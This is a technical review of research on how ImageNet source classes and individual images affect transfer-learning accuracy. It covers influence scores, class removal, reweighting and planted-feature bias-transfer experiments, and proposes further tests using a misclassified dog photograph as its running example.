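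A fuller analysis would compare the influence score with the change in accuracy for all 140,000 pairs of a removed class and a test image. Most pairs should show no change beyond chance. Accuracy should rise on the images with the most negative scores and fall on those with the most positive scores, by amounts that grow with the size of the score. This pattern would be far stronger evidence than 16 improvements out of 26, although the significance test would still need to account for the shared runs, for example by treating each of the 14 classes as one observation.

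The same comparison would show whether removing the class makes predictions worse on other images. "Sorrel horse" helps with CIFAR-10 overall, and the test set contains 1,000 horses. If removing the class corrects the prediction for one dog in most runs but makes ten horses harder to recognise, it is better to keep the class in the source dataset.

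## Removing many harmful classes and measuring accuracy on the whole task

A source class that causes one extra error in 10,000 test images is almost impossible to detect on its own. But removing 200 such classes could raise accuracy by two percentage points. Jain and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked ImageNet classes together for 11 target tasks, and accuracy clearly rose on most of them. Researchers already had some evidence that a smaller source dataset could be better.

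### Earlier evidence for smaller source datasets

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network than ResNet-18, on various parts of ImageNet. They tested it on several tasks, including PASCAL, in which a model has to find and label objects from 20 classes. When they removed every ImageNet class that overlapped with those 20, leaving 771 of the 1,000, the PASCAL score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8 out of 100. Pretraining on Places, a dataset of scenes, gave 53.8. Most of the benefit of ImageNet therefore did not depend on the target classes being in it, although the network's earlier layers kept learning from the PASCAL images and may have made up for some of the loss.

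In another experiment, extra classes reduced accuracy. Huh and colleagues split ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate objects and 478 of mostly living things. For each group, they compared a network trained on that group alone with one trained on all 1,000 classes, after refitting the second network's last layer to the group. In both cases, the network trained on the group alone did better. When they split the classes at random, so that similar dog breeds fell on both sides, the extra classes helped. The harm also depended partly on freezing the features. When they trained all the layers for a long time, the network first trained on all 1,000 classes did better on the objects, but it still had no advantage on the living things.

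This comparison favours the specialised network more than ordinary transfer would, because that network learned its features from the classes it is tested on. In ordinary transfer, the target task is new to both networks.

In *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning with Specialist Models*, Ngiam, Peng and colleagues (2018) found that the choice of source classes had large effects even with full-network transfer. They pretrained the Inception v3 network either on all of JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 classes, or on one branch of its label hierarchy. On Birdsnap, which has 500 bird species, accuracy was 74.2% with all of JFT and 80.7% with only its 5.4 million bird images. On Pets, which has 37 cat and dog breeds, accuracy was 92.5% with all of JFT and 96.7% with only its animal images. Pretraining on cars gave 79.8% on Pets, slightly worse than the 80.8% with no pretraining.

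Some of the gain may come from seeing each image more often. Every Inception network trained for two million batches of 1,024 images regardless of the size of its source dataset, which meant about seven passes through JFT but nearly 400 through the bird images. A longer run on all of JFT might have narrowed the gap.

### Results on 11 tasks

Jain and colleagues ranked the 1,000 source classes by their average influence over all of a task's test images. They removed the *K* classes with the most negative influence, trained new ResNet-18 source models on the rest, and adapted these models to the task with fixed features. They tried different values of *K* and averaged the accuracy over 10 runs. The table gives the best result for each task, in percent. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used only source classes related to the target classes by name.

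| Target task | All of ImageNet | Worst *K* classes removed | Change | Hand-picked classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.41 | 87.59 | +4.18 | 87.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16 | 83.64 | +2.48 | 75.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37 | 61.46 | +2.09 | 55.21 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 50.15 | 51.34 | +1.19 | – |
| Cars | 39.55 | 40.59 | +1.04 | 21.71 |
| Aircraft | 36.08 | 36.88 | +0.80 | – |
| Birdsnap | 38.42 | 39.19 | +0.77 | 26.74 |
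| Food | 56.19 | 56.85 | +0.66 | 39.36 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.69 | 87.03 | +0.34 | 82.28 |
| Caltech-256 | 74.97 | 75.24 | +0.27 | 67.42 |
| Flowers | 82.92 | 82.89 | −0.03 | – |

Accuracy rose most on Pets and did not rise on Flowers. On CIFAR-10, the average number of misclassified test images fell from 1,884 to 1,636. Based on the published standard deviations between runs, seven of the gains are more than four standard errors above zero. The gains on Aircraft, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are 1.3 to 2.5 standard errors above zero, so they could be due to chance.

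For CIFAR-10, these results show more than the influence scores, which only compare each class with its possible replacements. Nothing replaced the removed classes and accuracy still rose, so as a group they were lowering accuracy. Extra repetition can't explain the gain, because each source model makes 16 passes through its data. A model with fewer classes therefore gets fewer updates.

### Choosing *K* on the test images

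Jain and colleagues list only training and test images for each task and mention no validation set, so they apparently chose the best *K* by its test accuracy. The best of several noisy averages is usually an overestimate. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 0.40 points, so an average of 10 runs has a standard error of 0.13. If they had tried 10 values of *K* that were all equally good, the best average would be about 0.2 points too high, which is small next to a gain of 2.48 points. For Aircraft and the two Caltech tasks, the same calculation gives an overestimate of about two-fifths of the reported gain. On Flowers, even the best *K* was no better than using all of ImageNet.

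The ranking of classes also came from the test images. If "bookshop" happens to hurt these 10,000 images more than it would hurt other CIFAR-10 images, its score is too low, and removing it makes the method look slightly better than it is. This bias is probably small with 10,000 images, but it could be larger for Aircraft, which has 3,333. A cleaner experiment would rank the classes and choose *K* using half of the test images, then measure accuracy on the other half. Choosing *K* this way requires no new training, but changing the ranking would require training new source models.

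### Classes chosen by name

Jain and colleagues chose the hand-picked classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each target class, they looked up every ImageNet class directly above or below it in the hierarchy, and trained source models on only those classes.

On Pets, choosing classes by name gave 87.16% accuracy and achieved 90% of the gain from removing the worst classes, without using influence scores. This suggests that much of the gain came from specialisation. A small network that doesn't have to recognise fire engines can use more of its features for cats and dogs, even if the fire engine class never caused errors on them. The result doesn't rule out harm from misleading classes, because choosing by name would have removed most of those too.

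If specialisation explains the advantage, a larger network should gain less from specialising. Ngiam and colleagues repeated their experiment with AmoebaNet-B, which has over 550 million weights. The advantage of using the closest branch instead of all of JFT fell from 4.2 points to 1.9 on Pets, and from 6.5 to 5.2 on Birdsnap. They conclude that even large networks trade off some classes against others. However, the larger network also had fewer errors left to correct, so the smaller gain is only weak evidence about capacity.

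On CIFAR-10, using only the hand-picked classes gave 75.53% accuracy, 5.6 points lower than using all of ImageNet. Classes with unrelated names can still provide useful features. For example, Jain and colleagues found that "rapeseed" strongly influences CIFAR-10 images with yellow-green colours, and "starfish" strongly influences images with similar shapes, although CIFAR-10 has neither class.

The hand-picked sets probably also differed greatly in size. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so the set for Pets was presumably large. ImageNet labels cars only by broad type, so few of its classes would match the 196 specific models in Cars, where accuracy fell from 39.55% to 21.71%. Comparing each set with the same number of randomly chosen classes would show how much of the loss came from having too little data.

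### Which errors the removal repaired

After the harmful classes were removed, the models classified an average of 248 more CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The accuracy gain would be the same whether they corrected 248 errors and made no new ones or corrected 1,000 and made 752 new ones.

"Sorrel horse", the class suspected of causing the error on the dog photograph, helps with CIFAR-10 overall. The removal that raises accuracy by 2.48 points therefore leaves it in the source dataset. The photograph's classification could still improve, perhaps because the network has more capacity to learn about dogs, but it could also get worse.

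Jain and colleagues could use the models they already have to find out what changed, by comparing how often each image is classified correctly in the two sets of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to judge most single images, but groups of images would be much more informative. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of dogs, so each set of runs contains 10,000 predictions on dogs, which is enough to see whether the models became less likely to label a dog "horse".

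### Using the scores for other tasks and networks

Computing influence scores is easier to justify if researchers can reuse them. Jain and colleagues used scores from ResNet-18 to choose source classes for ResNet-50, a larger network, and report that the scores carried over relatively well. Researchers can therefore use a small network for the thousands of models they train to compute the scores, much as Zhang and colleagues use one to prune classes by label mapping.

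The scores carried over less well between tasks. When the target was another dataset, removing classes by their CIFAR-10 scores worked better than removing random classes, but not as well as using that dataset's own scores. Some classes may be poor source data for many tasks, while others are harmful only to particular ones. For example, removing car classes would presumably not reduce accuracy on Pets but would reduce it on a car classification task.

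Both experiments measured accuracy on whole tasks, so a ranking could carry over to ResNet-50 on average even if "sorrel horse" had no effect on that network's prediction for the dog photograph. Diagnosing an error in a ResNet-50 model would still require retraining ResNet-50 without the class.

### Full-network transfer

Jain and colleagues also used full-network transfer, but their table of 11 tasks covers only fixed features. The experiments by Ngiam and colleagues are more informative here, because they updated all the weights and tested ImageNet as well as JFT. They did not remove classes outright. They changed how often each class appeared in source training, giving source class *y* the weight

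*P*_t(*y*) / *P*_s(*y*),

where *P*_s(*y*) is the class's share of the source dataset and *P*_t(*y*) is the average probability that a source model gives it on the target images. If a class makes up 0.1% of ImageNet but receives an average probability of 2% on the target images, its weight is 20. The formula assumes that photographs with a given label look about the same in both datasets. Computing the weights takes one source model and one pass through the target images.

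They then sampled two million ImageNet images according to these weights, with repeats, which left only about 450,000 different images from the original 1.2 million. The results after full-network transfer, in percent, were:

| Target task | Inception v3, all of ImageNet | Inception v3, reweighted | AmoebaNet-B, all of ImageNet | AmoebaNet-B, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
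| CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| Food | 88.7 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Birdsnap | 77.2 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Aircraft | 88.8 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.2 |

Only Pets improved with both networks. Each figure is an average over five rounds of adaptation, apparently all from one source model, so differences of a few tenths of a point may come from randomness in source training. Reweighting JFT produced much larger gains, for instance from 88.2% to 94.1% on Aircraft with Inception v3. JFT has detailed labels for aircraft, while ImageNet has only broad ones such as "airliner", so giving more weight to ImageNet's aircraft doesn't teach the network to tell aircraft models apart.

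The weights themselves made a large difference. Ngiam and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 80 million images from the 4,000 JFT labels that best matched Pets. Accuracy was 97.1% with the calculated weights, 95.3% with equal weights, and 84.9% with the weights in reverse order. Only keeping or removing classes, without weighting them, may therefore miss part of the possible gain.

For CIFAR-10, the choice of ImageNet classes seems to matter much less once all the weights can change. Reweighting added 0.3 points with one network and nothing with the other, while removing classes added 2.48 points with fixed features. The comparison is inexact because the methods and networks differ. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, switching to full-network transfer gained far more than either reweighting or removal, so it is a better first step for anyone who only wants a more accurate classifier and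 can update all the weights.

### Adding features learned from the target task

One can also leave both the source dataset and the source model unchanged. In *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) propose REFINE, which adds a second, usually small network trained only on the target images. The last layer uses the frozen source model's features, *f*(*x*), together with the new network's features, *h*(*x*). Training adjusts only *h* and the last layer. When the source features lack something the target task needs, *h* can learn it.

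The table compares REFINE with ordinary fixed-feature transfer and with a network trained only on the target data. In the last two rows, the source dataset is CIFAR-10 with some labels changed at random. Accuracies are in percent.

| Source and target | No transfer | Fixed features | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
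| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of source labels changed | 56.1 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of source labels changed | 56.6 | 19.5 | 56.6 |

REFINE recovered most of the accuracy that fixed features lost, and it did slightly better than either alternative when the source features were useful. But in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it was still 2.2 points less accurate than no transfer, contrary to the claim in the paper's title.

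Xu and colleagues base that claim on a theorem about how fast the error shrinks as the number of target images grows. They prove that, for a certain class of smooth target functions, REFINE's worst-case error shrinks at least as fast, apart from logarithmic factors, as that of either training from scratch or fitting a linear layer to the source features. The theorem does not guarantee better accuracy for a particular number of images, so the shortfall on CIFAR-10 does not contradict it.

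None of these image experiments used ImageNet as the source, and their accuracies are far below the 94% that Jordan reached on CIFAR-10 without transfer, so it is unclear how much REFINE would add to a good ImageNet model. Unlike removing classes, REFINE needs neither the source data nor a new source model. In the label-noise experiments, its trainable part had only about 5% as many weights as the frozen model.

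REFINE might also correct the dog photograph, because *h* could learn dog features that outweigh the misleading ones. But the source model would still have any feature it learned from sorrel horses, and a correct label would not show whether that class had caused the original error.

### Whether influence scores are worth the compute

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data should be tested against simpler ways of selecting data, using the same total compute, including the compute used to find which data to change. This is a position paper about language models and reports no new experiments, but the standard applies just as well to selecting ImageNet classes.

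By this standard, the influence scores seem to take a lot of compute for their benefit on Pets. Spread over the 11 tasks, training the scoring models took roughly 340 GPU-hours per task, compared with about one GPU-hour for a single source model trained on all of ImageNet. The scores raised accuracy by only 0.43 points more than choosing classes by name. They look more worthwhile for CIFAR-10, where choosing by name lowered accuracy, although label mapping would be an alternative there that also takes less compute. Jain and colleagues did not compare their method with using the same compute to train a larger source model or to train for longer, either of which might have raised accuracy by more than 2.48 points.

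Matlin and colleagues think attribution is most useful when it identifies a general property of good or bad training data, which developers can then apply to new datasets without computing more scores. They consider a ranking of individual documents useful only for the training run that produced it. The ResNet-50 result suggests that rankings of whole classes can be somewhat more reusable. A general property would be more useful still. For example, if "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" rank low for CIFAR-10 because their photographs are cluttered, developers could test whether removing cluttered images from a different source dataset also helps.

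Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Suppressing harmful individual words and word fragments during training instead reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. Whole documents were too coarse a unit, and ImageNet classes may sometimes be too coarse as well, as in the flying lawnmower example.

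## What removal shows about the features a model has learned

Jain and colleagues write that, on the dog photograph, the downstream model "may be misusing a feature introduced by" the "sorrel horse" class. The removal test supports this, but it records only the final label, not the features the model used to reach it.

The claim is true only if training on sorrel horses created or strengthened a feature that the new last layer uses as evidence for "horse" or against "dog". Deleting the class could correct the label even if training on it had no such effect.

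### Other reasons why removal might work

The simplest explanation is that the network learned from the photographs to detect reddish-brown coats, or bodies with long legs and a long neck. CIFAR-10's horses often have these too, so the last layer learned to treat them as evidence for "horse". A coat-colour feature could make the model mistake any brown dog for a horse, while a body-shape feature would cause this error mainly with tall dogs.

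The features a source model learns may depend on the labels as well as the photographs. The model learns from a photograph only through the loss on its label, so it learns features that distinguish that class from the others. Coat colour, for example, helps distinguish a sorrel horse from a zebra. If both animals had the same label, the model might rely less on colour, even if trained on the same photographs.

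After the removal, the network also has one fewer class to distinguish, which could free some capacity for dogs. It loses about 1,300 training images too, which shortens training by about 20 of its 20,000 updates. Neither change seems large enough to matter much when researchers remove one class in 1,000, but both become serious explanations for any gain when they remove hundreds of classes to raise accuracy on a whole task.

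### What the most affected images have in common

The CIFAR-10 images most influenced by "starfish" share its shape, and those most influenced by "rapeseed" share its yellow-green colour. This is the best evidence that visible features are involved. Jain and colleagues give similar examples from other target datasets, where the images most helped by a source class look like its photographs: "maze" for scenes, "convertible" for cars and "cheeseburger" for food.

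Training on less data or having spare capacity would not obviously affect yellow-green images in particular, so the pattern suggests that the appearance of the source photographs matters. But it doesn't separate the effect of the photographs from that of their label, because the network learned from the two together.

The examples for "starfish" and "rapeseed" include both images that the class helped the model classify and images that it hurt. This makes sense if one feature can be useful for some images and misleading for others. For example, if yellow-green backgrounds are more common in images of frogs than of birds, a feature for that colour might help the model recognise most frogs but lead it to misclassify a bird in a meadow.

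However, the researchers named the shared features by eye, and people easily find something in common among eight or ten pictures, especially if they know the name of the class. Photographs of rapeseed also tend to show a flat field under a wide sky, so the network may have used the layout instead of the colour. To test for colour, researchers could measure the share of yellow-green pixels in all 10,000 test images and check that it correlates clearly more strongly with the size of the "rapeseed" influence than with that of unrelated classes. To test for shape, people who don't know the source class could try to pick out the most influenced images from a mixed set.

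### One misleading photograph

Scoring individual source images shows in more detail what went wrong. Jain and colleagues trained 71,828 models on random subsets of ImageNet's images and fitted a datamodel for each target example, with one weight per source image. Each datamodel had roughly 18 weights to estimate for every trained model, too many for ordinary regression to determine.

They used LASSO, which works like ridge regression but penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of the squared size. This penalty makes many weights exactly zero. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uncorrelated, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.02, a weight of −0.05 becomes −0.03 and a weight of −0.01 becomes 0. The method works well if a few source images strongly affect a given prediction and the rest hardly affect it. A zero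 weight means only that any effect was too small to pass the threshold.

The source images with the most positive scores were often near-copies of the target images, which Jain and colleagues call data leakage. The images with the most negative scores were misleading. One shows a flying lawnmower, which hurts the prediction for a similarly shaped airplane. Another, labeled "book jacket", hurts the prediction for a deer, possibly because the jacket has a picture of an animal on it.

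The lawnmower photograph is better evidence about features than the "sorrel horse" class, because removing one image in 1.3 million leaves the network's capacity and the amount of data practically unchanged. If the effect is real, it must come from what the image shows and how it is labelled. The label seems to be the problem, since training on this photograph pushes the network to give an airplane-shaped object a different label from ImageNet's airplanes. The same photograph might well help if it were labelled "airliner".

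Jain and colleagues report only the score. Retraining without the lawnmower or with a corrected label would be a good experiment, but they don't do it. The shape is also judged by eye, like the yellow-green of the rapeseed. The airplane and the lawnmower might share a plain sky as well as a silhouette.

The same 71,828 models could provide more information about the dog image. Each sorrel-horse photograph has its own weight for that image, so one could compare the most harmful photographs with the rest of the class. The harmful ones should be browner than average if coat colour is to blame, or show horses standing the way the dog does if pose is to blame. LASSO may set most of these weights to zero, so it would be better to add them up within groups, such as dark and light coats.

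### Why a null result proves little

If removing "sorrel horse" had not changed the prediction for the dog image, the network could still have been misusing a brown-coat feature, because ImageNet has plenty of other brown animals it could have learned that feature from.

A network can learn simple features from many different classes, so no single class is likely to be necessary for them. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) describes how networks trained on different natural-image datasets develop similar first-layer features, which respond to edges and patches of colour. Features become more specific towards the last layer, where removing one class may matter more.

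Deleting a class therefore reveals features specific to that class better than features it shares with others. If the deletion really does correct the error on the dog, a brown coat alone becomes a less likely explanation, because the model could still learn that feature from the many brown animals in the remaining 999 classes. A horse-like body, or that body combined with a brown coat, seems more plausible.

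In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested how easily a network can learn the same concept from other images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and looked for two concepts, snakes and sharp transitions from fine to coarse detail. For each concept they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations in one layer of the network. They then estimated which training images had contributed most to the probe's predictions, removed up to 10,000 of them, and retrained the network.

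The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept. The training set had about 2,190 photographs of snakes, and the largest removal took out more than four times that many images, though it may not have included every snake. Konz and colleagues conclude that learning a concept depends on many images rather than a few special ones.

The result is weaker for the second concept, which was tested on only 20 images, too few to reveal a change of less than five percentage points. The probe measures whether the concept is detectable in the network, but a feature could remain detectable while the network relies on it much less. The experiment also had no transfer stage, so it doesn't show whether a downstream classifier would have made the same mistakes.

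*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* makes a related distinction. This 2026 paper, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, separates how much a training example contributes to a learned representation from how much the result changes without it. For each individual animal in the training data, the method removes all its images, refits the probe, and computes

ΔAUROC = AUROC without the animal − AUROC with all animals,

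where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it. An animal can contribute a lot and still have a ΔAUROC near zero if others contribute the same thing. "Sorrel horse" could be like this for a brown-coat feature.

### Planting a feature in the source data

A cleaner test is to start with a known feature and check whether it remains after adaptation. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a small yellow square to some photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes without changing the labels. They trained one ResNet-18 on this dataset and another on ordinary ImageNet, then adapted both to target tasks whose training images had no squares.

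Finally, they added the square to the test images and measured

P( the model is wrong with the square | it was right without the square ).

This probability was higher for the models whose source data had contained the square. The two source datasets had the same photographs, labels and number of classes, so the difference must come from the square rather than from freed capacity or missing data.

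The effect was consistent across target tasks with fixed features and smaller under full-network transfer. On CIFAR-10, the other architectures that Salman and colleagues tried were more resistant than ResNet-18 under full-network transfer. They also put the square on random target training images, so that it no longer predicted any class. This removed the problem under full-network transfer but only reduced it with fixed features.

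They explain why a feature might survive with a linear classifier. Training on an image **x** with label *y* moves the weights **w** by a multiple of

(σ(**w** · **x**) − *y*) **x**,

where σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Each update points along the image itself. Suppose the source weights are (1, 2) and the second number in every target image is zero. Adaptation can then change the 1 but never the 2. If a test image has a 1 in the second place, the old weight still adds 2 to its score.

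This is only an analogy for the dog photograph, because fixed-feature transfer discards the source model's last layer. The source model's association between the square and dogs can carry over only if the square activates features that the new last layer uses for something else. That may be why putting squares on more of the source dog images made the source model more sensitive to the squares but produced no clear trend after transfer.

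An artificial square is much simpler than a horse's body, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural features. In one source dataset of cats and dogs, the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. In a comparison dataset, neither appeared with people. The model trained on the first dataset was then adapted to images of 485 cats and 485 dogs, none with people. With both kinds of transfer, it was still much more likely to label an image "dog" if the image contained a person.

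Another pair of source datasets each had equal numbers of old and young faces, but one over-represented old men and young women by four to one. The model trained on the skewed dataset still associated men with "old" after adaptation to a balanced set of women. It was also more sensitive to gender than the comparison model when the target data included men, even when there were as many women as men. These experiments are closer to the sorrel-horse case because the features are ordinary parts of photographs, but they are less tightly controlled than the yellow-square experiment because the source datasets contained different photographs.

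In the last experiment, Salman and colleagues kept all of ImageNet's classes and placed a yellow circle, which ImageNet models associate with "tennis ball", on CIFAR-10 test images. The predictions of models adapted from ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect. This shows that the sensitivity comes from ImageNet, but it may come from classes other than "tennis ball", such as lemon or orange. Removing "tennis ball", retraining, and adding the same circle again would show how much that class contributes.

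### Changing the coat as well as the source data

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, developed a way to find features like these when nobody knows them in advance. On Waterbirds, a task with the classes "landbird" and "waterbird", they compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. For each test image, they computed which Waterbirds training images each kind of network relied on. They then subtracted what the two had in common and grouped test images with similar remainders.

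One group of bird images had human faces in the background. To test whether the faces mattered, Shah and colleagues pasted faces into other test images. The average probability of "landbird" rose by up to 4 percentage points for the pretrained networks and hardly changed for those trained from scratch. A yellow patch raised the probability by 12 points for networks trained from scratch but lowered it for pretrained ones, so pretraining can remove a misleading cue as well as add one.

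A person still had to notice the faces. An image-and-text model produced the label "faces" for that group, but also "florist", so automatic naming is rough. The test that follows matters more, because pasting in a face can show that the label is wrong.

Shah and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with no pretraining. The same test could compare pretraining on ImageNet with and without the class "sorrel horse". One would measure the probability of "horse" for the dog photograph and for a copy in which the coat is grey. The numbers below are invented.

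| Source data | Brown coat | Grey coat | Effect of the brown coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Without "sorrel horse", if coat colour is the cause | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Without "sorrel horse", if it is not | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In both cases, removing the class lowers the probability of "horse" for the original photograph from 0.60 to 0.35. An ordinary removal test measures only this drop, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the brown coat has lost most of its effect, so the class had made the network rely on it. In the second, the coat matters as much as before, so the class must have raised the probability for some other reason.

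The recolouring test needs only the source models from the removal test. Recolouring may introduce other changes, such as unnatural edges, so it would be sensible to try several colours and to recolour one copy in its original brown as a control. Averaging over many brown dogs would make the result less dependent on one photograph.

### Locating the feature in the training images

An explanation method can also point to part of a training image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start by comparing gradients. The score of a training image *z* for a test image *t* is

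*S*(*z*, *t*) = cos( ∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*t*) ),

the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients with respect to the network's weights. If it is positive, a training step on *z* should also lower the loss on *t*. If it is negative, the step should raise it. They then differentiate the score with respect to each pixel of *z*, which gives a map of the regions on which the score depends.

In one example, the model labels a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images are a dalmatian that resembles the sheep and a picture with both a dog and a sheep. In the picture with both animals, the map highlights the dog.

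The network in this example was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but Bacha and George scored only images from Pascal VOC, the dataset used for the final training. If the confusion between sheep and dogs had come from an ImageNet class, their method could not have found it. One could extend the method to the source data by replacing the cosine with the two-stage influence score of Chen and colleagues and differentiating that score with respect to a source image's pixels. This would take more computation, and its accuracy would need separate testing.

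Their main numerical check is also modest. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they chose 20 helpful images from a held-out part of the training set. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and took one more training step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This shows that the maps contain information about a single update, but it falls well short of retraining a source model without a feature.

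A map also shows which part of an image matters, but not which property of that part. If it highlighted the bodies of sorrel horses for our dog, we wouldn't know whether the colour, the outline or the texture of the coat was responsible, since all three are in the same pixels.

It can, however, reveal a cause that is missing from the test image. Bacha and George put a red square on the sheep in a training set of sheep and cows. The network then often labelled sheep as cows when the square was missing. A standard map of the test image highlighted the sheep, because the square wasn't there, but the map of the training images highlighted the square. The dog error might likewise arise because the photograph lacks something the network has learned to associate with dogs. If so, searching the dog for a horse-like feature would find nothing useful.

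### Effects without a recognisable feature

Source training can affect the target task in ways that don't involve a recognisable feature such as a coat or a shape. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling small blocks makes objects unrecognisable but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. The researchers then compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random weights, updating all the weights in both.

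For photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks became smaller, as one would expect if the network was reusing visual features. For simple drawings, the advantage did not shrink. Pretrained networks also still learned quickly with very small blocks, while networks without pretraining slowed sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data.

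Only the target images were shuffled, not the source images, so this doesn't show what any ImageNet class contributes. A single class can hardly change the overall distribution of pixel values, so low-level statistics are an unlikely explanation for the dog. They could matter more when several hundred classes are removed, especially if those classes have unusual colours or backgrounds.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the mistakes that different networks made. Two networks adapted from ImageNet weights shared more mistakes with each other than either did with a network trained from scratch. The images that only the pretrained networks got wrong were mostly ambiguous. This fits the idea that source training can cause particular errors. But if both networks start from the same source weights, some of their shared mistakes may come from chance effects in that one source training run.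 Adapting two source models trained independently on ImageNet would show how many of the shared mistakes come from ImageNet itself.

With full-network transfer, a misleading feature may not come from the source data. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes face features that appeared after an ImageNet network had trained on only 100 to 600 images of celebrities. Most of the higher-layer features had no close match in the original network, though some were clearly modified versions of ImageNet features. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that with more target data, networks adapt earlier layers and reuse fewer original features. CIFAR-10's training set is large, so attributing a feature to a source class is safer for fixed-feature models than for fully adapted ones.

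### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Changing the source dataset in several ways would distinguish the explanations much better than deletion alone. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the dog. "Yes" means the error should become less frequent.

| Change to the source data | Coat colour in the photographs | Distinctions required by the label | One class fewer | Less data |
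|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "sorrel horse" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the photographs but merge the label with another | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete an unrelated class of the same size | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete as many random images | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recolour the sorrel horses | Yes | No | No | No |

The answers are less clear-cut in practice, particularly for merging. If "sorrel horse" and "zebra" share a label, the network no longer has to learn to distinguish them from each other, but it still has to distinguish both from dogs. Merging "sorrel horse" with "fire engine" would also keep the photographs, but would push the network to learn a feature that horses and fire engines share, which might well be the colour red. Testing several different merges would therefore give more convincing evidence than testing one.

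Jain and colleagues ran a version of the third experiment that measured accuracy on the whole task. Removing random classes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy much less than removing the most helpful ones, and removing the most harmful ones raised it. The effect therefore depends on which classes are removed, not just on how many classes or how much data. They don't report this comparison for the dog photograph, but the models from the 14-class test could provide it.

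Recolouring the horses is the most direct test of whether coat colour causes the error. It keeps every photograph and label and changes only the suspected feature, like the yellow-square experiment in reverse. One could give each sorrel horse a random natural coat colour, retrain about 40 source models, and compare them with 40 trained on the original photographs. It is difficult to change the coat without altering the background or leaving marks that the network could learn instead. An unchanged rate of this error would count against coat colour only if the network couldn't learn to use brown coats from other animals.

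One can deal with such substitutes by removing look-alike classes together. At first, this requires no new training, because about a quarter of the 7,540 random halves, or some 1,880 models, already lack both "sorrel horse" and "zebra". One can compute the influence of "sorrel horse" separately for runs with and without zebras. If the standard deviation of the output is 0.3, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.010, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.014. A much more negative influence when zebras are absent would mean that the two classes partly substitute for each other.

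The number of models that lack every class in a group falls quickly as the group grows, to only about 236 for a group of five. For a group that large, it would be better to train some new models on the full dataset without those five classes and others without five unrelated classes.

The last experiment changes the network instead of the data. First, one fits a linear probe to detect brown coats from the downstream model's features, using pictures that differ as little as possible in other ways. The probe gives a direction **v** of length 1 in the space of features. For the dog's features **φ**, the part along **v** is **φ** · **v**, and removing it gives

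**φ**′ = **φ** − (**φ** · **v**) **v**.

Suppose **φ** · **v** is 2, and the last layer's weights along **v** are 0.8 for "horse" and −0.4 for "dog". Removing the feature lowers the sum for "horse" by 1.6 and raises the sum for "dog" by 0.8. If "horse" was ahead by less than 2.4, "dog" overtakes it. Removing the same amount along random directions should rarely have this effect. If it often does, the dog image was simply close to the boundary between the two labels.

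This test takes minutes and shows whether the downstream model uses the feature, provided that the probe detects brown coats and not something that usually appears with them. It does not show which source class the feature came from, which would require repeating the test on models trained without "sorrel horse". If those models respond less strongly to the dog's coat, and suppressing the feature makes little further difference, removing the class corrected the label mostly by reducing the response to coat colour. If suppression still lowers the probability of "horse" just as much, the network learned to use the coat from other data, and removing the sorrel horses corrected the label in some other way.
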